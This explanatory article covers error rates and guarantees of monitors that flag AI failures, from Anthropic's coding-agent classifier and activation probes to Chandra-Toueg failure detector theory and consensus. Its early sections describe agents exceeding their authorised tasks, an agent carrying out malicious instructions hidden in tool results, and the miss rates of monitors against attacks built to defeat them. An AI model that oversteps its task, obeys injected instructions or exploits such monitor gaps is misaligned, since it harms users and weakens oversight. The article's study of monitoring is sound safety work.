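# Error rates and guarantees of automated monitors that flag AI system failures

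## What a failure monitor does and how it can be wrong

A failure monitor is a program or model that watches another system and raises an alarm when that system appears to have failed or become unsafe. Distributed systems, in which programs work together over a network, have used such monitors for decades to detect crashed machines. Companies that deploy AI models now use monitors to catch a wider range of failures, including harmful answers and actions no user asked for. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers on the practice and sorts it by how much of the work people do. In some cases, engineers inspect a system from time to time or wait for users to complain. In others, people and software share the work, or software detects problems and raises alerts on its own.

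Automated monitors make mistakes, and these matter because an alarm leads to a response, such as revoking an agent's access or calling an engineer at night. How drastic that response can reasonably be depends on what guarantees there are about the monitor's errors.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring is a loop. The system acts, the monitor reads some signal of what the system is doing, a rule turns that signal into a score or verdict, and a program or person responds. The system then continues, changes what it is doing, or stops.

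The simplest signal is the heartbeat, a message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a scheme in which every process (a running program) sends heartbeats to all the others. When process p has waited too long for a heartbeat from process q, p adds q to its list of suspects. If the heartbeat arrives later, p removes q from the list and allows it more time in future. An alarm that the detector may later withdraw is usually called a suspicion. p cannot distinguish a crashed q from a very slow one, because the only evidence in either case is a missing message.

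*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score a language model's output step by step as it is generated. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score falls below a set value, with low scores meaning danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page, and a classifier checks the riskier calls before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot affect the classifier's decision.

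A monitor can also read internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that controls a robot. A linear formula, fitted only on successful runs, estimates from the activations how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated progress lags too far behind that of a typical successful run.

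Monitors differ in their responses at least as much as in the signals they use. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. The software involves the human user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's August 2026 arrangement is more intensive. SecurityWeek reported that classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word), automated investigators examine the anomalies, and high-priority alerts page the company's staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

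### Counting the errors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding-agent tasks a day. Engineers assign the tasks, and software records every action each agent takes. A monitor reads each record as it grows and scores it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious behaviour. It looks for one kind of failure, in which an agent goes beyond what the engineer authorised. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

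The threshold is the score beyond which the monitor raises an alarm. With the threshold at 0.8, one day might come out like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Agent exceeded its task | Agent stayed within its task |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 19 |
| No alarm | 10 | 931 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The 19 alarms on healthy tasks are false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy tasks that set off an alarm, 19 of 950 or 2%. The ten failures the monitor did not flag are misses. The miss rate is the share of failures that were missed, 10 of 50 or 20%, and the detection rate is the remaining 80%. Neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate gives the share of alarms that are false, because each divides by a column total instead of the number of alarms. That share is 19 of 59 here, or about 32%, and it depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor.

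Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. If an agent begins copying passwords at 10:00 and the alarm comes at 10:07, the delay is seven minutes, by which time the passwords may have been stolen. Anthropic's classifier avoids this delay for the calls it catches because it classifies each call before the call runs. Schirmer and colleagues found that their simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions to mathematical problems after about half the steps. However, they count from the start of the solution, although the error may come later, and they average over detected failures only. Bhardwaj and colleagues also leave undetected failures out of their average. A monitor that caught only blatant early failures would therefore have a very short average delay.

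The table counts tasks, and it could have counted something else. The alarm unit is the thing on which one alarm counts, such as a single step, a conversation or a whole task, and a false alarm rate means little until someone names the unit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works through the arithmetic. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of p on each step, and a healthy task has n steps on which false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

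1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 5% this comes to 22.6% with five steps, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Real steps are rarely independent, since a task that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. Without independence, the task-level rate can lie anywhere between p and n times p, which for ten steps means between 5% and 50%. If the steps were independent, the company in the example would need a rate of about 0.1% per step to interrupt no more than 2% of healthy twenty-step tasks.

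Scoring a monitor over larger units, such as whole tasks, can also make it look better than it is. If the monitor flags a harmless command at step 2 and the task goes wrong at step 15, a count by task records a detection, even though the alarm had nothing to do with the failure.

### Moving the threshold

The company might find ten misses a day too many and lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Every record that scored above 0.8 also scores above 0.6, so the monitor still raises all its earlier alarms and adds new ones. Some of the new alarms catch failures it had missed, while others flag healthy tasks that look suspicious, such as one where the engineer did want the remote branches deleted. Detections might rise from 40 to 46 and false alarms from 19 to 95, which would make the miss rate 8% and the false alarm rate 10%. As long as the scores of healthy and failed tasks overlap, moving the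 threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

Anthropic's classifier shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses in a working product. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. It missed 6.6% of a separate set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and can only remove alarms. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the product is meant to spare users interruptions. A company guarding a production database could reasonably accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

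A better signal can reduce missed failures and false alarms at the same time. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals for catching wrong mathematical solutions. One was scores from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. The other was the probabilities the solving model had assigned to its own words, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, monitors using the separate model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while those using the solving model's probabilities caught about half.

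A signal can rank cases well and still detect few failures at the threshold a monitor uses. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Gao tested an activation monitor on an agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to hold across ten attempts at each case. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore calls the evidence insufficient, but even if the monitor had detected two more cases, it would have caught only 2 of 40.

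A stricter threshold does not always prevent false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail for AI agents that works by text similarity. Setting the threshold high enough that the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies cut detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. When the legitimate requests and the format of their source material changed, the guardrail at that same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from that model and 69 of 192 from a second one.

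### Why silence is weak evidence

Monitors raise no alarm on most tasks, but some of those tasks may still have failed. In the example, the odds that a task has failed are 50 to 950 before monitoring and 10 to 931 among tasks without an alarm, about a fifth as high. The factor that multiplies the odds is the miss rate divided by the share of healthy tasks that raise no alarm, here 0.20 / 0.98. If the miss rate were 98%, the factor would be 1, and the absence of an alarm would carry no information. A company that does not know its miss rate therefore cannot tell how much, if at all, the absence of an alarm lowers the odds of failure.

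The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Engineers can investigate an alarm and find that it was false, but they learn of a miss only if the damage comes to light in some other way. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 actions, so one action changes it by about two percentage points. The company collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Oversteps that nobody noticed are therefore missing from the set, and they may well be hard for a classifier to detect too.

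Other tests of the same product found different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research designed to defeat the classifier, the miss rate was 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. The figures do not contradict one another, because they come from different versions of the classifier and different failures, but they make it hard to know which number to use in the calculation above.

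A human reviewer's approval can be even weaker evidence that a command is safe. The testers in that study stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the rate fell to about 5% once they had clicked through 50 or more earlier prompts. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless.

### Three kinds of promise

The builder of a monitor might make three kinds of promise about its errors. The strongest is that the monitor is never wrong. *Quorum-Based Perfect Failure Detection Service* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2009) calls a service perfect if it eventually detects every failure and if each detection points to a failure that has already occurred. This definition sets no limit on how long detection may take. An alarm from such a monitor could justify an irreversible response, such as deleting a failed agent's workspace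 and giving its task to another agent.

A weaker guarantee is that the monitor eventually stops making mistakes, though nobody knows in advance when. Chandra and Toueg's heartbeat scheme is designed to do roughly this. Each wrong suspicion lengthens the waiting time, so if network delays have any upper limit, the waiting time eventually exceeds it and the wrong suspicions stop. (Both guarantees have several formal versions.) Any particular alarm may still come from the period of mistakes, so it supports a response that the company can reverse.

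The remaining guarantee is statistical and limits how often the monitor is wrong. In the method of Schirmer and colleagues, the user sets a tolerable false alarm rate, and a procedure picks the threshold from a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases kept apart from training. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It does not improve with time, so at a limit of 2%, the company should always be ready for up to 19 false alarms on an average day with 950 healthy tasks. A limit on false alarms does not limit misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The same method can limit misses, but that takes a separate calibration. For crash detection, *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2002) similarly specifies a detector by how fast it detects real failures and how well it avoids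 false detections, in systems where message delays and losses follow a probability distribution.

Two terms from the theory of programs help describe what a wrong alarm can damage. A safety property, a much narrower idea than "AI safety", requires that something bad never happens, for instance that no agent ever deletes the production database. Any violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing later in the run can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every task is eventually finished. No finite wait can refute it, because the good thing may still happen.

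If the company pauses an agent on every alarm, false alarms delay tasks and, if they never stop, may keep some from ever finishing, which is a loss of liveness. If the company lets two agents write to the same files because the monitor wrongly declared one of them dead, the files can be corrupted, which is a loss of safety. Chandra and Toueg design their algorithms so that a failure detector's errors can cause a loss of liveness but not of safety. In their main example, a group of processes must agree on a single value. If the detector forever misses real crashes and keeps reporting every healthy process as crashed, the processes may never reach a decision, but no two of them will decide on different values.

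## Detectors that are never wrong and detectors that are eventually right

In 1996, Chandra and Toueg gave exact definitions of the promises "never wrong" and "eventually right". Their theory covers only crashes, in which a process stops and never resumes. Suppose five servers, A to E, run the company's coding agents and monitor one another. Each server keeps its own list of the servers it suspects have crashed, so at noon A may suspect E while B does not.

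In this theory, a process is correct if it never crashes during the run. A server that works today but will crash next Tuesday is not correct in this sense.

### Completeness and accuracy

Completeness properties require a detector to notice crashes, and accuracy properties limit how often it may suspect healthy processes. In the formulas below, Π is the set of all processes, F(t) is the set of processes that have crashed by time t, and H(q, t) is the set of processes that q suspects at time t. "Crashed" is the set of processes that crash at any time in the run, and "correct" is the set of all other processes. t comes from an imaginary clock that the processes cannot read.

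| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Eventually every correct process permanently suspects every crashed process | ∃t ∀p ∈ crashed ∀q ∈ correct ∀t′ ≥ t: p ∈ H(q, t′) |
| Weak completeness | Eventually at least one correct process permanently suspects each crashed process | ∃t ∀p ∈ crashed ∃q ∈ correct ∀t′ ≥ t: p ∈ H(q, t′) |
| Strong accuracy | No process suspects another before it crashes | ∀t ∀p, q ∈ Π − F(t): p ∉ H(q, t) |
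| Weak accuracy | There is a correct process that nobody ever suspects | ∃p ∈ correct ∀t ∀q ∈ Π − F(t): p ∉ H(q, t) |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects a correct process | ∃t ∀t′ ≥ t ∀p, q ∈ correct: p ∉ H(q, t′) |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some time, there is a correct process that no correct process suspects | ∃t ∃p ∈ correct ∀t′ ≥ t ∀q ∈ correct: p ∉ H(q, t′) |

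A detector has a property only if the formula holds in every possible run, whichever processes crash and whenever they do so.

A detector needs both completeness and accuracy to be useful. If every server permanently suspects every other server, the detector satisfies strong completeness, and if no server ever suspects another, it satisfies strong accuracy. Completeness also doesn't limit how long the detector can take to suspect a failed server.

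Pairing each of the two completeness properties with each of the four accuracy properties gives eight classes of detector. The diamond in the symbols means "eventually".

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Q | Weak (W) | ◇Q | Eventually weak (◇W) |

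Suppose server E crashes while A, B, C and D keep running. With a perfect detector, all four eventually suspect E, but not before it crashes, and they never suspect one another. With a strong detector, all four also eventually suspect E, but the only limit on wrong suspicions is that at least one healthy server, say C, is never suspected. A, B and D may be wrongly suspected repeatedly.

An eventually perfect detector may wrongly suspect any server for a while, but after some moment only E, the crashed server, remains on the lists. An eventually strong detector only has to stop suspecting one healthy server. If that server is C, the servers may keep adding A, B and D to their lists and removing them forever. A group that needs a coordinator can still make progress once every server is willing to wait for the same live one.

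### From eight classes to four

The two rows of the table are equivalent because processes can share their suspicions. In Chandra and Toueg's procedure, every process regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. When p receives a list from q, it adds q's suspects to its own output and removes q, since the message is evidence that q was alive when it sent it.

If E has crashed and only A has detected it, A's messages spread the suspicion to B, C and D. A message that E sent before the crash may still arrive and briefly remove E from a list. But these messages run out while A keeps sending its list, so E eventually stays on every list, which turns weak completeness into strong completeness.

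The procedure preserves all four accuracy properties, even though it can spread false suspicions. If no server ever suspects C, no list containing C circulates. If the correct servers stop suspecting C only after some time, lists naming C may still arrive afterward, either old ones still in transit or ones from servers that are about to crash. After these have arrived, C's next message removes it from each server's list, and it is not added again.

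P is therefore equivalent to Q, S to W, ◇P to ◇Q, and ◇S to ◇W, meaning that a program can turn a detector of either class in a pair into one of the other. That leaves four classes, which differ only in accuracy. Detectors with equivalent guarantees can still differ in how many messages they send. *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems* (Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo, 2004) arranges the processes in a ring, where each one polls only the nearest successor it does not suspect. With 100 healthy machines, this eventually takes at most 200 messages per round, compared with about 10,000 when every machine sends heartbeats to all the others.

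### A crashed process and a slow one

A missing heartbeat can mean that a server has crashed or that it is slow, and if message delays have no upper limit, no amount of waiting can rule out a slow server. If server E crashes, a complete detector must still make some server suspect it eventually, even though E could be alive given what that server has observed.

Larrea and colleagues prove this by comparing two runs. In one run, E crashes at time 0. Completeness requires some correct server, say B, to suspect E permanently from some time t onwards. In the other run, no server crashes, but all of E's messages arrive after t. B has received the same messages in both runs up to time t, so it suspects E at time t in both. In the second run this suspicion is wrong, which violates strong accuracy. A detector that waits longer only makes t later, and one that never suspected E would be incomplete.

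The argument requires only that a delay longer than t is possible. It therefore also applies to systems where delays have an upper limit, provided that the limit is unknown or starts to hold at an unknown time.

Weak accuracy fails in these systems too, although it protects just one process. Larrea and colleagues show this with a chain of similar runs. E's messages are late until the other servers suspect E, then D's are late until the others suspect D, and so on. The chain ends with a run in which no server crashes but every server has been suspected at some time. No detector can therefore guarantee accuracy from the start in these systems, whether strong or weak, even if at most one process can crash.

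A perfect detector does exist if the limits are known and always hold. Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov, in their survey *The Failure Detector Abstraction*, calculate how long a process p must wait for a reply from q before it can conclude that q has crashed. They measure time in steps of a process's program. If a message takes at most Δ steps of its sender to arrive, q needs at most s steps to receive a request and reply, and p can take at most δ steps while q takes one, the longest possible wait is

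ρ = Δ + s·δ + δ·Δ.

The three terms are the maximum times for the request, q's work on it, and the reply. The last two contain δ because q may be running δ times more slowly than p. With Δ = 100, δ = 2 and s = 5, p waits 100 + 10 + 200 = 310 steps. If p has received no reply after 310 steps, q has crashed.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the limits behind it. Freiling and colleagues use the term assumption coverage for the probability that a system's assumptions hold where it runs. Most networks, including the internet, offer no real-time guarantees, and measured internet delays have a long tail of very late messages. On such a network, a longer timeout makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. A detector that is perfect under its assumed limits will suspect a healthy machine the first time a message arrives later than those limits allow.

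### What the consensus result adds

Comparing two runs shows that a complete detector must sometimes suspect a healthy server. This argument still allows a detector that withdraws its wrong suspicions and eventually stops making them. A result from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) rules out such a detector in systems with no timing limits.

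The paper is about consensus, in which processes must agree on a single value, here 0 or 1. It assumes that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and that at most one process may crash. However, messages and processes can be arbitrarily slow, and the processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash. Fischer and colleagues prove that under these conditions, every protocol that prevents processes from deciding on different values, and that can produce either value, has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

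The proof uses states of the system from which both decisions are still possible. At least one starting state must be of this kind. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, two that differed only in one process's input would lead to different decisions. But if that process stayed silent, the others would have the same information in both cases and would reach the same decision. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, some order of steps and deliveries lets the next process act on its oldest message and still leaves both decisions possible. Repeating this forever gives a run in which no process crashes and every message arrives, but the processes never decide. The possibility of a crash is enough to rule out a guaranteed decision, because the protocol must be able to continue without any one process.

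This limits failure detectors because an eventually weak detector is enough to solve consensus when a majority of the processes are correct, as Chandra and Toueg show. A program that implemented such a detector without timing assumptions would let the processes reach consensus without them too, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible. Every other class in the table has guarantees at least as strong, so none of the eight can be implemented without timing assumptions.

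Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching consensus in practice. They called for models with realistic assumptions about timing, and for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

A detector can still provide useful information about crashes without timing assumptions, as long as it does not have to decide which processes have crashed. *Heartbeat*, by Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, describes a detector that counts the heartbeats arriving from each neighbour. A neighbour's counter grows without limit unless the neighbour crashes, in which case the counter eventually stops. The detector uses no timeouts and outputs only the counts. A sender can use them to avoid repeating a message forever to a crashed receiver, by resending only when the receiver's counter has risen. Among detectors that output lists of suspects, the weakest that can do this is the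 eventually perfect detector, which cannot be built without timing assumptions.

### How a timeout can become long enough

Real networks are usually neither perfectly regular nor completely unpredictable. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer described two models between these extremes, known as partial synchrony. In one, message delay and relative processing speed have limits, but the limits are unknown. In the other, the limits are known but hold only after an unknown moment, the global stabilisation time. In Chandra and Toueg's model, the limits are unknown and also hold only after an unknown moment. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of Lynch's work, credits the Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer paper with changing how engineers build and reason about distributed systems, and lists failure detectors among the ideas that followed from it.

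| Timing of the system | Strongest detector in the table that a program can implement |
|---|---|
| Known limits that always hold | Perfect |
| Limits that are unknown, or hold only after an unknown time, or both | Eventually perfect |
| No limits | None of the eight |

For the middle row, Chandra and Toueg use the heartbeat scheme described earlier. Each process keeps a separate timeout for every other process. When a heartbeat arrives late, the receiver withdraws its suspicion of the sender and lengthens the timeout for that sender by a fixed amount.

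Suppose A watches B with a timeout of 2 seconds, which grows by 1 second after each mistake. From some moment on, the gaps between the arrivals of B's heartbeats always stay below 5.5 seconds, although neither A nor its designers know that figure. Some of the gaps after that moment might look like this:

| Gap between heartbeats | Timeout | What A does | New timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2 s | Nothing | 2 s |
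| 2.4 s | 2 s | Suspects B for 0.4 s | 3 s |
| 5.0 s | 3 s | Suspects B for 2.0 s | 4 s |
| 3.8 s | 4 s | Nothing | 4 s |
| 4.6 s | 4 s | Suspects B for 0.6 s | 5 s |
| 5.4 s | 5 s | Suspects B for 0.4 s | 6 s |

No later gap can exceed 6 seconds, so A never wrongly suspects B again. Once the limit holds, A makes at most four mistakes. In general, the maximum number of mistakes is the limit minus the current timeout, divided by the increase per mistake and rounded up. Here that is (5.5 − 2) / 1 = 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

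A may also have made any finite number of mistakes before the limit began to hold, and each lengthened the timeout. If ten mistakes during a network outage raised the timeout to 12 seconds, A will make no more mistakes about B. But the algorithm never shortens the timeout, so if B then crashes, A will take 12 seconds instead of 2 to suspect it. Doubling the timeout after each mistake would cut the maximum in the example from four mistakes to two, at timeouts of 2 and 4 seconds, but would leave A with a timeout of 8 seconds instead of 6.

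The general proof has the same structure. Strong completeness holds because a crashed process stops sending heartbeats, so every correct process eventually times out on it, and no later heartbeat removes the suspicion. For accuracy, suppose that A wrongly suspected B infinitely often. The timeout would eventually exceed the true limit on the gaps between heartbeats, and A could no longer time out on B. The number of wrong suspicions must therefore be finite.

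The proof fails without a limit on the gaps, and the algorithm can fail too. If the gaps between B's heartbeats last 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and keep growing like this, each one exceeds the current timeout by a second. A then keeps making mistakes forever, even though every heartbeat arrives.

Withdrawing wrong suspicions matters as much as lengthening the timeout. Chandra and Toueg count one mistake each time a detector adds a live process to its list of suspects, however long the process stays there. If all five servers permanently suspected one another, they would make a finite number of mistakes, only 20, but their detectors would be useless. Chandra and Toueg therefore also consider a requirement they call repentance, under which a process that has proof that a suspicion was wrong must withdraw it.

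### What "eventually" leaves open

An eventually perfect detector can make its last mistake long after the network has settled down. In the example, A's fourth mistake requires a gap of more than 5 seconds. If the limit of 5.5 seconds already holds but such a gap occurs only once a year, A may work without error for eleven months and then wrongly suspect B again. A's records from those eleven months would look the same as its records from after the last mistake.

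No finite observation can confirm or refute eventual accuracy. A detector may make a mistake after a thousand days without one, and its thousandth wrong suspicion may be its last. A single wrong suspicion, however, refutes strong accuracy. Strong accuracy is therefore a safety property, and eventual strong accuracy is a liveness property.

Calling a detector eventually perfect therefore requires a proof from assumptions about the network. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) reviews 14 detectors that are eventually perfect or behave similarly, and lists only two as proven to belong to the class. In the paper's tests of 13 of these detectors on a real network, the one that most often performed best under relaxed limits on detection time was not one of those two. The paper also notes that existing proposals for detectors based on machine learning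 do not establish that the learned detector belongs to any of Chandra and Toueg's classes. Good test results are still a sound reason to choose a detector, but they only show how it performs under the conditions tested, and no test can show that its mistakes will end.

Chandra and Toueg point out that no real system can make a condition hold forever, but they argue that it doesn't have to. If the task ends, as consensus does, the condition only has to hold for long enough to finish it. If the task goes on indefinitely, such as delivering a stream of messages to all servers in the same order, the condition only has to hold repeatedly, each time for long enough to make some progress. They still write "forever" in the definitions because, in a system without timing limits, a single step can take any amount of time, so no number of seconds could define "long enough".

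This answer is convincing for tasks that can wait. If the servers need 30 seconds without a wrong suspicion to reach a decision, and the detector makes one brief mistake a month, it hardly matters whether the mistakes ever stop. The answer is less useful to an engineer who has to act on one particular suspicion, which may come from a period when the detector is unreliable.

### The weakest detector that solves consensus

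Reliable detection is hard to achieve, so it is useful to know how little of it a task needs. *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* (Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, 1996) proves that the eventually weak detector is the minimum for consensus when a majority of the processes are correct. It is sufficient, and a program can use the output of any other detector that can solve consensus to produce the output of an eventually weak one, so every such detector provides at least as much information about failures.

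Two detectors can be comparable in this sense even when their definitions suggest otherwise. Suppose a detector is strongly complete, but only a majority of the processes ever stop suspecting some particular correct process. Its completeness is stronger than the eventually weak detector requires, but its accuracy is weaker. Chandra and colleagues report that an algorithm can still convert it into an eventually weak detector as long as a majority of the processes are correct.

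The general proof uses a detector called Omega, which gives each process the name of one process to trust instead of a list of suspects. The names may differ between processes and change for a while, but eventually all correct processes trust the same correct process. Omega is easy to convert into an eventually weak detector, because each process can suspect every process except the one it trusts.

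The hard part of the proof is to obtain Omega from an arbitrary detector D, given only that some algorithm can use D to solve consensus. D's output could be a coded statement such as "p has not crashed, and either q or r has" rather than a list. Chandra and colleagues avoid decoding it by having the processes collect and share samples of D's output, then use them to simulate many runs of the consensus algorithm that works with D. Some simulated runs end in 0 and others in 1. By comparing them, the processes can find either a process whose input determines the outcome or one whose next step does. That process must be correct, because if it had crashed, the others could not find out which outcome it had determined, and the algorithm would fail. As the samples accumulate, all correct processes settle on the same such process and trust it.

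Processes can therefore reach consensus without finding out which of them have crashed. It is enough that they all eventually rely on the same live process, even if nobody knows when that has begun and they never stop wrongly suspecting the others.

This result holds only when a majority of the processes are correct. If half or more may crash, consensus requires a strictly stronger detector, and Chandra and Toueg show that even an eventually perfect one is not enough. While the detector is still making mistakes, each half of the group could suspect that the other has crashed, and the two halves could decide separately. With a strong detector, which never suspects one particular correct process, consensus is possible even if all processes but one may crash. *The weakest failure detectors to solve certain fundamental problems in distributed computing*, by Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues,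 later identified the weakest detectors for consensus and several other tasks for any number and timing of crashes.

Some tasks do need a perfect detector. Chandra and Toueg's example is terminating reliable broadcast, in which one process is supposed to send a message to all the others. Every correct process must eventually deliver the same thing, either that message or a notice that the sender is faulty, and the notice is allowed only if the sender really is faulty. A perfect detector solves this task for any number of crashes. An eventually perfect one cannot solve it even if at most one process may crash, because the processes cannot wait forever for a silent sender and cannot take back a notice that turns out to be wrong.

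## Acting on a suspicion that a machine has crashed

### Two servers in charge at once

Replacing a crashed server may be irreversible, like announcing that a sender has failed. Suppose the company keeps a list of which agent may edit which files. Server A, the primary, makes every change to the list and sends a copy to server B, the backup. B monitors A and takes over making the changes if it suspects that A has crashed.

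This rule is safe with a perfect detector. B suspects A only after A has crashed, so the two servers never act as primary at the same time. The only drawback is that nobody can change the list between the crash and the suspicion.

With an eventually perfect detector, B may take over from A while A is still working. Suppose B's timeout is 10 seconds and a network fault delays A's heartbeats by 15 seconds, while some of the company's programs can still reach A. A gives agent X the right to edit the payroll code. B, which has not received that change, gives the same right to agent Y. When A's heartbeats arrive, B withdraws its suspicion. By then there are two versions of the list, and the agents may have overwritten each other's work. Even if the detector never makes another mistake, this one was enough to damage the data.

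A longer timeout makes such takeovers rarer but prolongs the outage after a real crash. In *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (2011), Leners, Wu and colleagues list timeouts of 60 seconds in Google's file system GFS, 30 seconds in the batch computation system Dryad, and at least 12 seconds in Chubby, which manages locks for other programs. They argue that a perfect timeout may not exist, because a delayed request in a data centre can take several orders of magnitude longer than a normal one. Timeouts that adapt to measured delays help only partly, because adapting takes time and the load can change suddenly.

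Engineers either design the response to a suspected crash so that a wrong suspicion does no damage, or make sure that the suspected machine has stopped before its replacement takes over.

### Responses that stay safe when the detector is wrong

Guerraoui (2000), in *Indulgent Algorithms*, calls an algorithm indulgent if it tolerates unreliable failure detection. Guerraoui and Raynal, in *The Information Structure of Indulgent Consensus*, use the term for consensus algorithms that stay safe no matter how the failure detector behaves, such as Chandra and Toueg's.

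Acting on a false suspicion can be harmless, as it is in some database transactions. When a transaction changes data on several servers, a coordinator asks each server to vote on whether to make the changes permanent. If a server waits too long for this request, it can suspect that the coordinator has crashed and abort the transaction. Freiling and colleagues point out that this is safe even if the coordinator is merely slow, because the server could have forced the same outcome by voting no. A false suspicion aborts one transaction, which the user can try again.

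The best timeout can also change during a single transaction. Freiling and colleagues recommend waiting longer at the start, so that every server has a chance to vote yes. Near the end, once the votes have settled the outcome, quickly suspecting a slow coordinator of having crashed can save time if a faster server replaces it, even though the suspicion is wrong.

Guerraoui also shows that indulgent algorithms are uniform, meaning that their guarantee of agreement covers servers that later crash as well as those that survive. This is because the other servers cannot distinguish a crashed server from a slow one. A silent server may already have made a decision and may return to act on it, so the algorithm has to prevent a conflict with that decision whether or not the server has crashed.

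To make the task list indulgent, the company would stop letting B take over whenever it suspects that A has crashed. Instead, a group of servers would agree on each change and its place in the order. This is called atomic broadcast, and Chandra and Toueg prove that any solution to consensus also yields a solution to atomic broadcast, and vice versa. If B wrongly suspects A, both may propose changes, but every server applies the same changes in the same order. A also remains a full member of the group, even if all the others suspect it forever. They must still deliver its messages, and it must deliver theirs.

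### A round of consensus with three wrong suspicions

Chandra and Toueg's consensus algorithm for eventually strong detectors lets a group use unreliable suspicions safely. Suppose servers A to E must decide whether agent X or agent Y gets a task. The servers take turns as coordinator, with A in round 1, B in round 2 and so on. Each server stores an estimate, the value it currently favours, and a timestamp, the number of the round in which it last adopted a coordinator's proposal. Timestamps start at 0.

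Each round has four phases:

1. Every server sends its estimate and timestamp to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator waits for estimates from a majority, here three servers. It picks one with the largest timestamp and sends it to everyone as its proposal.
3. Each server waits until it either receives the proposal or suspects the coordinator. If it receives the proposal, it adopts it, sets its timestamp to the current round and replies with an acceptance. If it suspects the coordinator, it keeps its old estimate and replies with a refusal.
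4. The coordinator waits for replies from three servers. If all three are acceptances, it broadcasts the decision.

A server that has not received a decision goes on to the next round. The broadcast is reliable, meaning that if any correct server receives the decision, all correct servers eventually do.

Now suppose A is healthy, but C, D and E wrongly suspect it. In phase 2, A receives estimates from itself, B and D. All have timestamp 0, so A may choose any of them, and it proposes X.

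| Server | Estimate and timestamp before | Suspects A? | Reply | Estimate and timestamp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, 0 | No | Acceptance | X, 1 |
| B | Y, 0 | No | Acceptance | X, 1 |
| C | Y, 0 | Yes | Refusal | Y, 0 |
| D | X, 0 | Yes | Refusal | X, 0 |
| E | Y, 0 | Yes | Refusal | Y, 0 |

Only two servers accepted, so any three replies include a refusal and A cannot announce a decision. The round has failed, but no server has decided anything. If A's proposal reaches C later, C ignores it because C has already left that round.

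In round 2, B is the coordinator. If its three estimates include A's or its own, the largest timestamp is 1 and B must propose X. If the estimates from C, D and E arrive first, all the timestamps are 0 and B may propose Y. Either proposal is safe because no machine has decided on X.

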